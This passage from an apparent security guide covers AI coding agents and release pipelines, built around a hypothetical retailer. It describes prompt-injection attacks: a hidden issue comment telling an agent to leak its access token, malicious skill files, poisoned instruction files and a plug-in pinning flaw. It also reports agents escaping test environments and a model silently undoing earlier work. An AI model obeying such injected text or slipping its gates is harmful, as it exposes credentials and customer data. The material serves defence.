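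Some rules are simple enough for a program to enforce without human review. *xDECAF* (2026) describes an open-source tool that checks written constraints against a data flow diagram. The retailer could use such a tool to block any flow of dates of birth to an outside company, so that Ana only has to review cases that need judgement.

### What developers at a small company found difficult

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well existing threat modeling methods suit a small company whose product uses generative AI. The researchers searched the literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 papers to eight, and chose three methods from these. They then applied the methods to the company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports for them. The system's diagram had 10 processes, seven data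 stores and 27 data flows.

They compared the results with a standard list of ten kinds of risk in applications built on language models, nine of which were relevant. All three methods found threats of leaked information, poisoned data and excessive use of computing resources. Two also found prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. None found threats in the other five relevant categories, which include weaknesses in components from outside suppliers and giving an AI system too much power to act.

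Seven of the company's developers read a report of the results and rated the three methods. They preferred the only one with its own software tool. They gave all three their lowest scores for finding threats that arise from how people work with the system. Before they could adopt such methods, the developers said, they would need links to their existing ticket system, clear ownership, templates and short training sessions.

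The study is small and exploratory. It covers one system, and the developers judged the methods from a report without using them. It tested manual and partly automated modelling, not threat-model diffs. Still, a diff that arrives as a ticket with a named owner would meet two of the developers' requests. The gap in coverage is harder to fix, because a diff cannot show a change in something the model never included. The retailer could reduce this gap by listing every outside package and AI service as a component, so that the diff shows any new supplier.

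### Errors in the extracted model

An extractor that misses 15% of the items in a model, as Schneider and Scandariato's tool did, is unlikely to miss them independently. If the agent had used a storage library for the courier export that the extractor did not recognise, the extractor could have missed the flow, its destination and the crossed boundary together. The chance of missing all three differences is therefore probably higher than the 0.3% (0.15³) it would be if the misses were independent.

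Language models can read a wider range of code than a keyword search, but they make different errors. In *Code2UML* (2026), agents drew diagrams from source code. In the component diagrams, 99% of the connections were real, but only 47% of the expected elements were included. Some omissions are sensible in a summary diagram, but a threat-model diff needs to include the small connections that a summary would leave out.

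Language models can also produce inconsistent results. *Recovering Software Architecture Intent from Historical Work Items using Generative AI* (2026) found that small variations in an early step of its process grew into larger structural differences between runs. Suppose the retailer's model contains 300 facts and 1% of them vary at random each time a language model extracts them. Each comparison would then show about three false differences, or 450 a week, and Ana would soon stop reading them. An extractor with fixed rules makes the same mistake in both versions, so the mistake doesn't appear in the diff. It is safer to use a fixed-rule extractor for the comparison and a language model to suggest anything the extractor may have missed.

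Some changes leave no trace in the retailer's files. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions in a public registry of tools for AI agents. The registry does not keep versions of the tools' definitions, so nobody can tell from its records whether a tool with the same name now does something different. Similarly, if the courier hands its side of the shared folder to a subcontractor, new people can read the data, but the retailer's code and threat model stay the same.

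### Slow drift

Security drift occurs when a deployed system gradually departs from its intended security through changes that each looked acceptable, as when the data export grew between January and March. An alert threshold can also hide drift. Suppose the retailer's rules alert Ana when the deletion period for the courier's files grows by more than a week. After complaints from the courier, agents extend it from seven days to ten, then to 13, then to 16. Comparing each version with the previous one shows an increase of only three days each time, so Ana is never alerted. Comparing each version with the approved model shows increases of three, six and nine days, so the third change triggers an alert.

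This works only if the baseline stays where she left it. If the pipeline saves every unreviewed model as the new baseline, each comparison will again show only three days of changes.

Small changes can also combine to expose data. One week an agent lets a reporting tool read the customer table, and the next week another agent lets a help page query the reporting tool. If the table, the tool and the page are all in one trust zone, both connections go on the weekly list, although together they may open a path from the public internet to every customer's record. The comparison therefore needs to cover what data each outside party can reach through any chain of components, as well as individual connections. One method includes a search for attack paths that cross several boundaries (Pecka and colleagues).

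### Intentions that appear nowhere in the code

An extractor can find that the export sends phone numbers, but not that the retailer promised customers never to share them. Such promises may exist only in a contract, an old email or someone's memory. They are part of what Krentsel and colleagues call the requirement gap, which deriving the threat model from code cannot close.

The fault in the retailer's invoice page is harder to catch with a diff. When the agent dropped the condition that an invoice must belong to the logged-in customer, it added no component, flow or permission, and the page still read the same table through the same account. A diff would have shown the loss only if the approved model had listed that condition as a security check and the extractor could detect it in the code. For a rule this important, a test in which one customer requests another's invoice is more reliable.

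Old work items, the tickets in which teams planned features, can help recover some of what a team intended. In the study of historical work items, a language model could reconstruct the planned architecture from them without seeing the code. But the team had organised the tickets by who was available to do the work, and the reconstructed architecture copied those divisions. People who know the product therefore need to correct a reconstruction like this before anyone uses it as a baseline.

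### When the agent writes the model that judges it

Agents already draft threat models in commercial products. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* explains that Codex Security, a service that searches repositories for vulnerabilities, writes a first draft from the code. Customers can edit the draft, and the edited version determines what later scans look for and what they report first. The auditing agent in *Code-Augur* (2026) also writes its own threat model, with fields for what an attacker controls, where the trust boundaries lie and what is out of scope. The out-of-scope field limits which failures the agent may report.

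A mistake in a threat model that an agent draws can be hard to spot. If the agent wrongly assumes that the courier is a trusted part of the company, it may build the export on that assumption and then draw no boundary between the company and the courier. The diff would show a new flow inside one zone. Someone who took control of the agent could produce the same result on purpose.

Adam Shostack suspects that language models' tendency to favour their own output could be worse in threat modelling than in hiring, where researchers have measured it (Shostack + Associates' *Appsec roundup* (2026)). There is better evidence that models make other errors in threat modelling. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), models that had to assign threats to STRIDE categories sometimes invented categories or references, or gave an explanation that contradicted their answer. The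 paper advises against trusting the tested models to do threat modelling on their own, although stronger models may make fewer such errors.

Tarandach objects to using language models for threat modeling at all, arguing that they return familiar material that loosely fits the system. The objection seems too strong if a knowledgeable person corrects the first draft, but it is a fair warning about a draft that nobody checks. The retailer can let an agent suggest threats while keeping the baseline, trust zones and sorting rules where its coding agents lack permission to edit them. A separate program should do the extraction, and observed traffic can provide a check that does not depend on any agent's description.

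### How often the model needs revision

Frichot argues that threat models change more slowly than code. The flow of data into a payments service, for instance, stays much the same whoever writes the next pull request. If this is right, a team may not need to revise its threat model nearly as often as its agents change the software.

Frichot offers no measurements, but the claim is plausible for most edits. Rewording a page or speeding up a query normally doesn't change the trust boundaries. In the illustrative figures above, only seven of 150 changes a week need Ana's full attention, but finding those seven requires comparing all 150 with the approved model. The slower pace of threat models therefore justifies asking people for fewer revisions, but not running the comparison less often. Frichot also warns that agents' changes can each look reasonable and still take the product in a direction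 that nobody chose.

Like any approval, a threat model can also go out of date while the code stays the same. If criminals start to target couriers' shared folders, or the courier merges with a competitor, the change won't appear in any diff of the retailer's software. So Ana also needs to schedule a review of the assumptions, perhaps every six months, with people who know the business.

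## Modelling threats to the agents and the build pipeline

The retailer's threat model covers the invoicing service and its data, but not the agents that write the service or the pipeline that builds it. An attacker who can influence the coding agent can influence every later version of the product, whereas a stolen customer password exposes only that customer's invoices. If the attack goes unnoticed for eight weeks at 150 changes a week, the retailer will have 1,200 changes to re-examine, and it can't trust the same agent to re-examine them.

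The problem is older than AI. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix, described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to the login program and copies this behaviour into every new compiler it builds. Reading either program's source code would not reveal the attack. A coding agent is easier to influence than a compiler because it may follow instructions in any text it reads. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recommends treating the agent as untrusted code that runs with the developer's privileges.

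### How outside material becomes a deployed change

Jha and colleagues describe the security of coding agents along three dimensions. Information is everything that influences the agent's reasoning, such as prompts, project files, error messages and stored notes. Authority is what the agent has permission to do. Autonomy is how much the agent decides without a person checking. An attack typically enters as information and does its damage through the agent's authority. The more autonomy the agent has, the fewer chances people have to stop the attack.

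| Outside material | Information | Authority | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a bug report | The agent reads the report in order to fix the bug | The agent can edit code and holds an access token | Nobody reads the change before it merges |
| Plug-in | Its instructions join the text the model reads | It can reach whatever the developer's account can reach | It updates itself when a session starts |
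| Package | The agent picks the package's name | Its install script runs on the build server | The agent installs it without asking |

The survey rates the worst outcome of 21 kinds of threat at each level of autonomy. At level 2, where a person approves each set of edits, the damage stays in the repository. At level 3, the agent runs commands itself, so a malicious package can take effect on a developer's machine or a build server. At level 4, where people see only the finished result, all 21 threats can reach production. The researchers based these ratings on their judgement of the literature, not on counts of incidents.

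Ben, who owns the retailer's agents, can draw a data flow diagram of the pipeline like the one Ana has for her service. Jha and colleagues suggest five trust boundaries for it. Four separate the agent from the developer, the model, its tools, and external packages and plug-ins. The fifth separates the local machine from the cloud.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model reads. It works because the model receives instructions and data in a single stream and cannot reliably tell them apart.

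In July 2026, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. They had hidden instructions in a comment that GitHub doesn't display but that an agent receives. The instructions were meant for the project's agent for spotting duplicate reports. They cited a made-up "maintenance verification mode" and directed the agent to copy the workflow's access token to a place from which a later step could leak it. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found this attack in a search of about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments.

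Nakibly and Babo found only 43 such attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items, but the attackers had chosen their targets. More than half of the attacks addressed a maintainer's own agent, and one in five named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had read the project's configuration first. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, a small, fast model carried out 19% of them. No model carried out any after they removed the hidden comments.

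Removing hidden comments before an agent reads anything is therefore an easy control to add, but projects that use such comments to coordinate their own agents would need another channel. These projects accounted for two thirds of the 2,281 hidden texts in the study. They may need another channel anyway, since anyone who can post a comment can forge the markers these projects use. In ten projects, the markers recorded approvals or bypassed checks.

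The control does not stop visible instructions, which the study did not count. Filtering by suspicious phrases works badly on GitHub. In one test, 116 of the 123 candidates left after an initial clean-up were false alarms, many of them people discussing prompt injection. Documentation also contains many legitimate instructions, such as installation commands. Because no filter will catch everything, the agent's permissions have to limit what a successful injection can do.

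### Plug-ins, and what pinning promised

A plug-in adds instructions, tools or connections to an agent and runs with the permissions of the person who installed it. Agents find plug-ins through marketplaces, which are catalogues that list where to fetch each one. A plug-in can contain skills, and even a skill that is only a text file can misdirect an agent. Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 malicious skill files in August 2026. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026), the attacks worked about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code.

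Reviewing a plug-in before installing it helps only if the plug-in stays the same. The security company AIR has reported that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through takeovers of their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. The usual defence is pinning, in which the marketplace records the 40-character identifier of the commit a reviewer approved, and the agent is supposed to install exactly that commit. GitHub tells developers that pinned installs are "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", meaning that later changes to the repository cannot affect them.

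AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, showed that pinning a plug-in to a commit did not guarantee that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot or Gemini CLI would run the code a reviewer had approved. Each agent requested the approved commit but did not check that it had received that commit. Someone who controlled the plug-in's repository could therefore serve different code while the pin still appeared to be in force. That code could then run with the user's permissions, without anyone clicking anything.

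Even a trustworthy marketplace could not fully prevent this, because the agent, not the marketplace, turns the identifier into files. The agent therefore has to compare the fetched code with the pin and stop if they differ. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), this fix takes one line.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. By late September, Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) had found no sign of a fix for Copilot, and Google had decided to retire Gemini CLI for most users instead of patching it. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 did not mention the flaw, so a team that updates only when the notes list a security fix would have stayed exposed.

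AIR sells a plug-in marketplace and says that its customers were unaffected, so it benefits when people are alarmed about other marketplaces. Its headline figure of "millions" is the number of agents exposed to the flaw, not the number attacked. There is good evidence for the flaw, since OpenAI's public change log includes a matching fix.

The attacker needed control of the plug-in's repository, and might have had it as the author or gained it by stealing a maintainer's account or acquiring the project. The retailer can keep its own copy of each reviewed plug-in and let its agents install only from those copies, so that they no longer depend on the original repository. In May, GitHub (2026) began a public preview that lets a company centrally set the marketplaces for all its Copilot users. Keeping copies delays security fixes from a plug-in's author, because someone at the retailer must first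 review and copy them.

### Package names that models invent

The models behind coding agents often invent the same package names repeatedly, so attackers can register those names before anyone tries to install them. One study that Jha and colleagues cite found that at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open-source models did not exist, with more than 200,000 different invented names in total. Current models may invent packages less often.

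The evidence that this route is a risk comes more from measurements and experiments than from known attacks. Tencent (2026) reported in February that risky dependency choices were pervasive in real coding-agent workflows. Attackers could study which packages a particular model tends to choose, then exploit known flaws in those packages or plant malicious ones. But Jha and colleagues found no study of how often a package name invented by a model leads to malicious code running on someone's machine.

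Real packages can cause similar harm. In another incident in the survey, a compromised version of a package launched the AI coding assistants already installed on developers' machines, gave them permissive settings, and used them to search for passwords and keys.

The control is to check a package after the agent chooses it and before it is installed. The check needs to cover the package's age, maintainers and origin as well as its existence, because the attacker has made sure that the package exists. Tencent has built a tool that runs such a check before the agent's command executes.

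The retailer could require a person to approve any package first published less than 90 days ago, though this would delay legitimate new packages. The rule should exempt new versions of established packages so that it doesn't hold up urgent security patches. Those versions need a separate check, because attackers sometimes compromise established packages.

### Stolen credentials

The maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, used AI to sort incoming bug reports. VictorStack AI's *Clinejection Incident Analysis and Release-Pipeline Hardening for WordPress/Drupal Agent Teams* (2026) gives a timeline of the incident. A researcher reportedly told the project privately on 1 January 2026 that outsiders could exploit this setup through prompt injection. The weakness became public on 9 February, and Cline removed the AI workflows. On 17 February, someone published an unauthorised version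 of Cline's command-line program with an altered install script. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

The attacker could still publish eight days after the workflows were removed. A credential still works after the route by which it might have leaked is closed, so its owner has to assume it leaked and replace it.

Pillar Security describes a campaign in which an attacker broke into the pipeline of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and stole credentials for publishing to a marketplace for editor extensions. The attacker then published a malicious extension that launched every major coding agent on a developer's machine with maximum permissions and asked each one to collect access keys.

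Short-lived credentials limit this kind of damage. A separate service issues the agent a credential that works for one task and soon expires. A credential valid for one hour would cover a whole Copilot session and be useless to a thief the next day, but it would not stop an attacker who acts within the hour. The retailer also has to run the issuing service, protect it and accept that work stops when it fails.

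### Altered instruction files

Most coding agents look for a project instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and treat it as guidance from the project's owner. An outsider can include such a file in a pull request. If the agent reviewing that pull request loads its instructions from the file, it takes instructions from the person whose change it is reviewing.

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real GitHub workflows in repositories created for the purpose. In one test, a pull request added a security check with a subtle flaw, together with an instruction file saying that another team reviews that kind of code. Claude's review did not report the flaw, though Claude found it when the file was absent.

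In 10 of 14 paired comparisons, text that was harmless in a pull request description was effective when placed in an instruction file. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both of the instruction-file attacks tried on them. However, each attack was run only five times, and resisting every run is statistically compatible with a true attack success rate as high as 43%.

An agent's settings file needs the same protection. On 22 July 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to Hyrax (2026), a user approved only the fetching of a web page, but hidden text on the page led Kiro to rewrite the file that controls which programs it runs. In the researchers' demonstration, the new program sent out the computer's name and the username every ten seconds. AWS had fixed the flaw in April.

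Attacks on instruction files do not always work. In the campaign that Pillar Security describes, the attacker also replaced a project's instruction file, but Claude Code refused to follow it. Such a refusal depends on how the model responds each time, so it is safer to load instructions and settings only from the approved version of the project and to deny the agent permission to edit them. Agents that improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions cannot work under this restriction and need different safeguards.

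### What the controls cost in useful work

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires. Isolation means running the agent in a separate environment, such as a container or virtual machine, that cannot reach the rest of the company's systems and is deleted after the task. Default-deny network access blocks all connections except those on a short list of approved ones.

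These controls work best in combination. Isbarov and colleagues cite the writer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The survey by Jha and colleagues describes an attack in which a public bug report led an agent to copy the contents of a private repository into a public pull request. The agent had permission for each step. A token limited to one repository would have stopped the attack, but a network allowlist would not have, because any such agent must be able to reach GitHub.

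Isbarov and colleagues measured what some controls prevent and what they cost. They ran nine attacks and five ordinary review tasks under each arrangement.

| Control | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 | Attacks that still worked, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Keep the access token off the build machine's disk | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files, from the agent's copy of the code | 4 | 3 |
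| Let the agent comment but not merge | 4 | 9 |
| Token, tool and Markdown controls together | 4 | 2 |
| Review only trusted authors' changes | 4 | 0 |
| Token, tool and Markdown controls, for trusted authors only | 3 | 0 |

Keeping the token off the disk blocked none of the five ordinary tasks, so every project should do it. Restricting tools blocked one task that needed to run commands. Accepting only trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders, but it would not help against a malicious instruction file that someone had already merged. Letting the agent comment but not merge prevented it from merging a bad change by itself, but did not stop any attack from misleading the review. With only five tasks, each blocked task counts as a 20% loss, so the measured losses are only a rough guide.

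The experiment did not measure isolation or network rules, and their drawbacks depend on the job. An isolated agent cannot investigate a fault that appears only with live data. An agent without open internet access cannot look up a library's current documentation, and someone has to maintain an internal copy of the package registry for it. Storing a copy of the documentation inside the environment makes up for some of the lost access.

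Asking a person to approve each risky action is more flexible, but people who receive too many requests stop reading them. One compromise is to let permissions expire automatically. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime* (2026) describes an August update to Codex that grants permissions for a single turn of the conversation and limits what each session can execute.

In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation got out of their test environments, which shows that isolation has to be tested. The test should use the real pipeline. Isbarov and colleagues ran 69 possible attacks live and compared the results with those of three simulators. Fourteen attacks worked live, but one simulator rated 10 of them as safe and the other two missed all 14, because none of the simulators reproduced the files and credentials present on a real build machine.

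### A permission table for one coding agent

Ben wants the retailer's coding agent to be able to edit the invoicing service but not the gates its changes must pass, the credentials it uses or the rules for deployment. The repository host, the credential service and the network have to enforce these limits, because an attacker may be able to override limits that are only written in the agent's instructions.

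The pipeline runs the agent's code whenever it tests a change, so an agent with no credentials of its own could write a test that reads the pipeline's credentials. The test stage therefore needs the same isolation as the agent and must not have access to deployment keys. A separate stage that starts only after approval can hold those keys.

| Resource | The agent may | The agent may not | Who can change this |
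|---|---|---|---|
| Product code | Edit its own branch and open a pull request | Merge, or write to the live branch | Chloe |
| Tests | Add new ones | Change or delete protected ones, such as the test for reading another customer's invoice | Chloe |
| Gates and pipeline files | Read them and suggest changes in a ticket | Edit them | Chloe |
| Instruction files and agent settings | Read the approved copy | Edit them, or load them from an unmerged branch | Ben |
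| Packages and plug-ins | Install from the retailer's reviewed copies | Install from anywhere else | Ben |
| Credentials | Use a one-hour token for one repository | Create or extend credentials, or read anyone else's | Ben |
| Network | Reach the model, the repository and the internal package registry | Connect to anything else | Ben |
| Customer data | Use invented records | Read real ones | Ana |
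| Deployment rules and live servers | Read the release history | Change the rules or start a release | Ana |
| Approved threat model and provenance log | Read the threat model | Edit either one | Ana |

A misled agent could still write a harmful change to the product, because editing the product is its job. But the change would have to pass gates that the agent could not weaken. Ben should use a harmless script to try each forbidden action from the agent's account, and repeat this after every update to the agent or the pipeline. Asking the agent to try the actions is not enough, because if it declines, Ben won't learn whether the system would have stopped it.

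## Deciding which changes may be released

Limits on the coding agent's permissions stop it from weakening the retailer's gates, but they don't determine what the gates should check. Chloe, who owns the merge gate, must release or refuse about 150 changes a week. She can have a person spend an hour on only a few of them. An automated check can cover them all in minutes, but it will miss flaws it wasn't designed to find.

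### What each gate can detect

Chloe can choose from five kinds of gate. The table's last column applies each one to the faulty invoice page, where the agent's faster query no longer checked whose invoice it was.

| Gate | What it can detect | What it tends to miss | The faulty invoice page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tests, which check that old behaviour still works | Features that a change has broken | Anything no test exercises | Caught only if a test has one customer request another's invoice |
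| Static analysis | Known dangerous patterns in the code | A missing check, which leaves no pattern | Probably missed |
| Hidden tests, which the coding agent cannot read | Code written to satisfy the visible tests | Requirements nobody thought of | Caught if the hidden tests include that request |
| Independent AI review | Faulty logic, and changes that go beyond their stated purpose | Rules nobody told the reviewer | Caught if the reviewer knows the rule and notices the missing condition |
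| Human approval | Changes that work but that the company would not want | Flaws in code the person has no time to read | Caught if the person reads the query and knows the rule |

It makes sense to run the gates that take the least effort first, so that nobody has to review a change that fails them. The same version of a change has to pass every gate. If an agent edits its change after the third gate, the earlier passes apply to code that the retailer will not release, so the change has to start again. The last automated run should also test the merged result, because two changes that each work alone can break each other.

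### Regression tests and rollback

In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models break working code over a series of requests. They gave six models 542 short Python tasks, each with an initial request and seven follow-ups. The follow-ups asked the model to validate inputs, accept more kinds of input, store results for reuse, add a feature, restructure the code, add logging and speed up the algorithm. After every request, the researchers reran the task's original tests.

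Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost behaviour that had worked at the start. For five of the six models, the biggest loss came when they added validation or accepted more kinds of input. Among the 384 failures that the researchers classified by hand, the most common fault, at 28.6%, was new validation that rejected valid inputs. An agent asked to make a page safer could likewise lock out genuine customers.

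The researchers then added a gate. If a change lowered the share of tests passed, the model received the last good version and one more attempt. DeepSeek-V3's average final score rose from 75.8% to 87.9%, and the share of its tasks that lost working behaviour fell from 43.2% to 12.5%. Reminding the model of the earlier requests without using the gate raised the score to only 80.1%.

The improvement in the final score somewhat overstates the gate's effect, because the run with the gate happened to start from better code. DeepSeek-V3's score fell by 11.8 points over the eight requests without the gate and by 3.2 points with it, so the gate prevented a loss of about 9 points rather than 12. The gate also used the same tests as the final score, so the experiment shows that retesting is useful for protecting behaviour that the tests cover, but it did not measure the effect on other behaviour.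 None of the tests concerned security, and the models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are much older than the ones in current coding agents.

The release gate in the experiment kept a faulty change if the second attempt was even worse. Chloe can use a stricter gate that leaves the old version running instead. She also needs tests of what the software must refuse. Most regression tests check that customers can do what they should, so a page that shows every customer's invoices to everyone would still pass them.

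### Repairs that add new flaws

When a gate blocks a change, the agent usually tries to repair it. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) tested such repairs with four Claude models and 26 programming tasks chosen to invite security mistakes. Two scanners and a separate AI reviewer examined each program. The model that wrote the program then revised it, and the scanners checked the revision.

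Revisions based only on the AI reviewer's comments and related security guidance reduced scanner findings by an average of 42%. When the model also received the scanners' reports, the reduction was 57%. The same scanners produced both the reports and the final count, so part of the extra improvement may come from code that avoids the patterns the scanners look for without being safer.

Between 15% and 22% of the repairs, depending on the model and the arrangement, introduced a type of finding the code did not have before. A repaired change therefore has to go back to the first gate, even if the repair looks small.

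Surikov also repeated each task ten times per arrangement, and on average about 81% of a task's runs reached its most common verdict. Much of the variation may come from the model writing different code each time. But AI reviewers can also give different answers about the same code, and an agent can unintentionally exploit this by resubmitting code that was refused. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain flaw 20% of the time, at random. If the agent submits the same code five times, the chance that the flaw gets through at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Chloe can prevent this by letting a refusal stand until the code changes, and by sending a change to a person after its third refusal.

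### Sealed tests and 1,094 merged changes

*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a pipeline that replaces more of human review than most do. Its agents use a product as a customer would, report what breaks, write repairs and merge them. Over seven weeks, the pipeline merged more than 1,094 pull requests into two cryptocurrency trading products, for about $0.38 each. Its own regression tests found no regressions in the merged code.

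One failure shows why the release decision does not rely on the coding agent's tests. An agent wrote a service for testing trading strategies on past data, and all 38 of its unit tests passed, but nobody had started the service and sent it a real request. The service would have accepted every job, but each job would have failed because the agent had never connected the parts that supplied the data.

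The Kitchen Loop uses a sealed test card. The coding agent writes out exact commands and the exact results a user should see, including at least one bad input that the program must reject. A second agent follows the card in a clean copy of the project, without access to the task, the code changes or the first agent's conversation. The test fails automatically if the second agent edits any product file. Roy gives this job to the weakest model available, because a stronger one might work out what an incomplete card meant, and the omission would go unnoticed.

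The seal hides the code from the tester, but the coding agent still chooses what to test. For the retailer's invoice page, an agent would probably write a card that checks the loading time and tries a nonexistent invoice number, but it might not try another customer's invoice. Someone else has to write that test, and it should be hidden from the coding agent. Detailed error messages can gradually reveal a hidden test, so the gate should report which requirement failed but not the exact input.

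Models from other companies also review each pull request in the Kitchen Loop, and five rules can slow or stop the pipeline. Only two are fully automatic. One stops new work when more than ten pull requests are open, and the other stops it after ten rounds in which the agents found nothing they could do. A third pauses the loop after several regression failures in a row, three by default. The last two only warn a person, one when quality declines and the other when an obviously bad planted input gets through.

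The 1,094 merges are good evidence that such a pipeline can keep running at about 150 changes a week per product, but weak evidence that the products stayed secure. The finding of no regressions covers only what the tests could detect, as Roy says, and those tests mainly checked whether trades and market signals were correct. He lists automatic security monitoring as an unsolved problem.

The tests did not always work, either. For about 20 rounds, the demonstration trades ran without a necessary access key, so they tested very little. People also found faults that the pipeline had let through. They most often stepped in because a model had resolved a conflict between two changes by silently undoing earlier work, which somebody had to notice before reversing the merge.

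Roy reports no security incidents, but the loop was sensibly isolated from live systems, real wallets and customers' data. The lack of incidents therefore mostly reflects that isolation. An attacker who wanted to exploit the merged code would do so after the product's release.

### How maintainers treated agents' security changes

Most projects still rely on a person to accept or reject an agent's work. Two studies from 2026 examined how people made this decision for changes meant to improve security. Both used the same public collection of 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened by mid-2025, so the studies are not independent.

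*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) used a keyword search and then manual review to identify 1,293 security-related pull requests from AI coding agents. Maintainers merged 61.5% of those they had decided on, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other requests. The median time to a decision was 3.92 hours for security requests and 0.11 hours (under seven minutes) for the others. Security requests also averaged 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0 for the others.

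Much of the difference in acceptance is associated with the size of the request, so extra caution about security may not explain all of it. Description length served as a rough measure of size. Among requests with descriptions of up to 69 words, maintainers merged about 86% of the security-related ones and 84% of the rest. Among requests with longer descriptions, the merge rate was 6.8 percentage points lower for security-related ones.

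Maintainers of the same projects merged a higher share of people's security requests, 79.2%, although this comparison doesn't adjust for size. They usually decided faster on the agents' security requests, with a median of four hours compared with seven for people's. A four-hour delay adds little when a flaw has been in the code for weeks. But the mean for agents' security requests was 97 hours, so some repairs waited much longer.

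In the second study, from April, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) examined what the accepted changes contained. For *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, they used stricter keywords and an AI model to select 675 requests. Maintainers had merged 52.4% of them, or 61.8% excluding requests still open, almost the same as in the January study. A scanner found that 15.4% of the 675 had added at least one possible vulnerability.

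Maintainers do not seem to have been filtering out these flaws. Based on the study's figures for each agent, about 14% of merged requests had a new finding, compared with 13% of rejected ones. Maintainers gave no reason for 38.8% of the rejections, and another 12.3% were requests that had gone inactive. The strongest predictors of acceptance included how often the project merged requests overall and how often it had merged the same requester's earlier work.

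Maintainers may have been right to ignore some of the findings. More than a third concerned text-matching patterns that can run very slowly, a weakness that attackers can exploit only in some programs. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that reviewers missed real flaws, but it is no evidence that their decisions kept flagged code out.

Both studies selected requests by their stated purpose, so a request to speed up an invoice page, as in Chloe's case, would have counted as ordinary work. Maintainers decided half of the ordinary requests in under seven minutes. People give more attention to changes labelled as security work, but a change that accidentally removes an access check doesn't have that label.

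### Whether a person has to read the code

Many engineers hold that nobody can properly approve a change they don't understand. Approval without that understanding leaves what Romanchuk and Bondar call a responsibility vacuum. Reading the code can also reveal problems that no test checked for, as it did with the key-value store that kept only seeds. Over time, people who stop reading the code may lose the knowledge they need to write good requirements or to act quickly in an emergency.

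Roy, by contrast, argues that the code can remain a black box if the tests are strict enough, and that people should spend their time deciding what the product must do and how to prove that it does. In his projects, this took 30 to 60 minutes a week when the loop ran smoothly. With about 150 merges a week per product, that is at most 24 seconds per change, so nobody was reading the code in any detail.

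The best argument for this position is that a test can be reused. If Chloe spends an hour reading a change, she learns about one version, but if she spends that hour writing a test in which one customer requests another's invoice, the test will also check every later version. Skimming 150 changes also takes up the reviewer's time and gives the company a false sense of security.

But owning the tests can become as unmanageable as reading the code. Roy's two products have more than 13,000 tests between them, far too many for one person to know well. Someone could own a few dozen that express the most important requirements, but would have to trust the agents with the rest. Roy also accepts that the method depends on being able to list what the product should do, and he advises against using it for safety-critical work that has no strong outside check.

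Current practice doesn't show how best to decide which changes to release. Roy cites a survey in which 69% of professional developers carefully reviewed every change an agent made, and another study in which 90.6% of agents' pull requests received no human review. Both figures could be accurate, because a developer may read the code before opening the pull request. Neither shows which practice leads to safer software.

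The disagreement depends largely on whether a requirement can be expressed as a test. It is easy to test that an invoice total equals the sum of its lines, but hard to test that no outsider can reach customers' data, because there are too many possible routes and an attacker will look for one that the tests left out. For requirements like the first, Roy's position seems right, and reading every change would be a poor use of time. For requirements like the second, tests are necessary but not enough, so a person should also read the code that controls access. The retailer needs people to take responsibility for the tests for all 150 changes, and to read and understand the few changes that could expose customers' data or money.

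### Why a third reviewer adds little

If people cannot read everything, more AI reviewers can be added, but how much they help depends on whether they miss the same flaws. If each of three reviewers misses 20% of flaws, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. At 1.5 serious flaws a week, the retailer would then release fewer than one a year.

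Real reviewers share blind spots. They may have learned from similar data, and they read the same change with the same missing information. Let *s* be the share of flaws that no reviewer can see, *m* the chance that a reviewer misses any other flaw, and *n* the number of reviewers. The share that gets through is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ⁿ.

The table uses *m* = 20% and compares no shared blind spot with one that covers 10% of flaws.

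| Reviewers | Flaws released if mistakes are independent | Flaws released if 10% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.03% |

If reviewers share a blind spot that hides 10% of flaws from all of them, three reviewers let through about eight serious flaws a year, and adding more reviewers can't bring the share let through below 10%. This assumes that each reviewer misses 28% of all flaws. If each missed only 20%, including those in the blind spot, three reviewers would still let through 10.1%.

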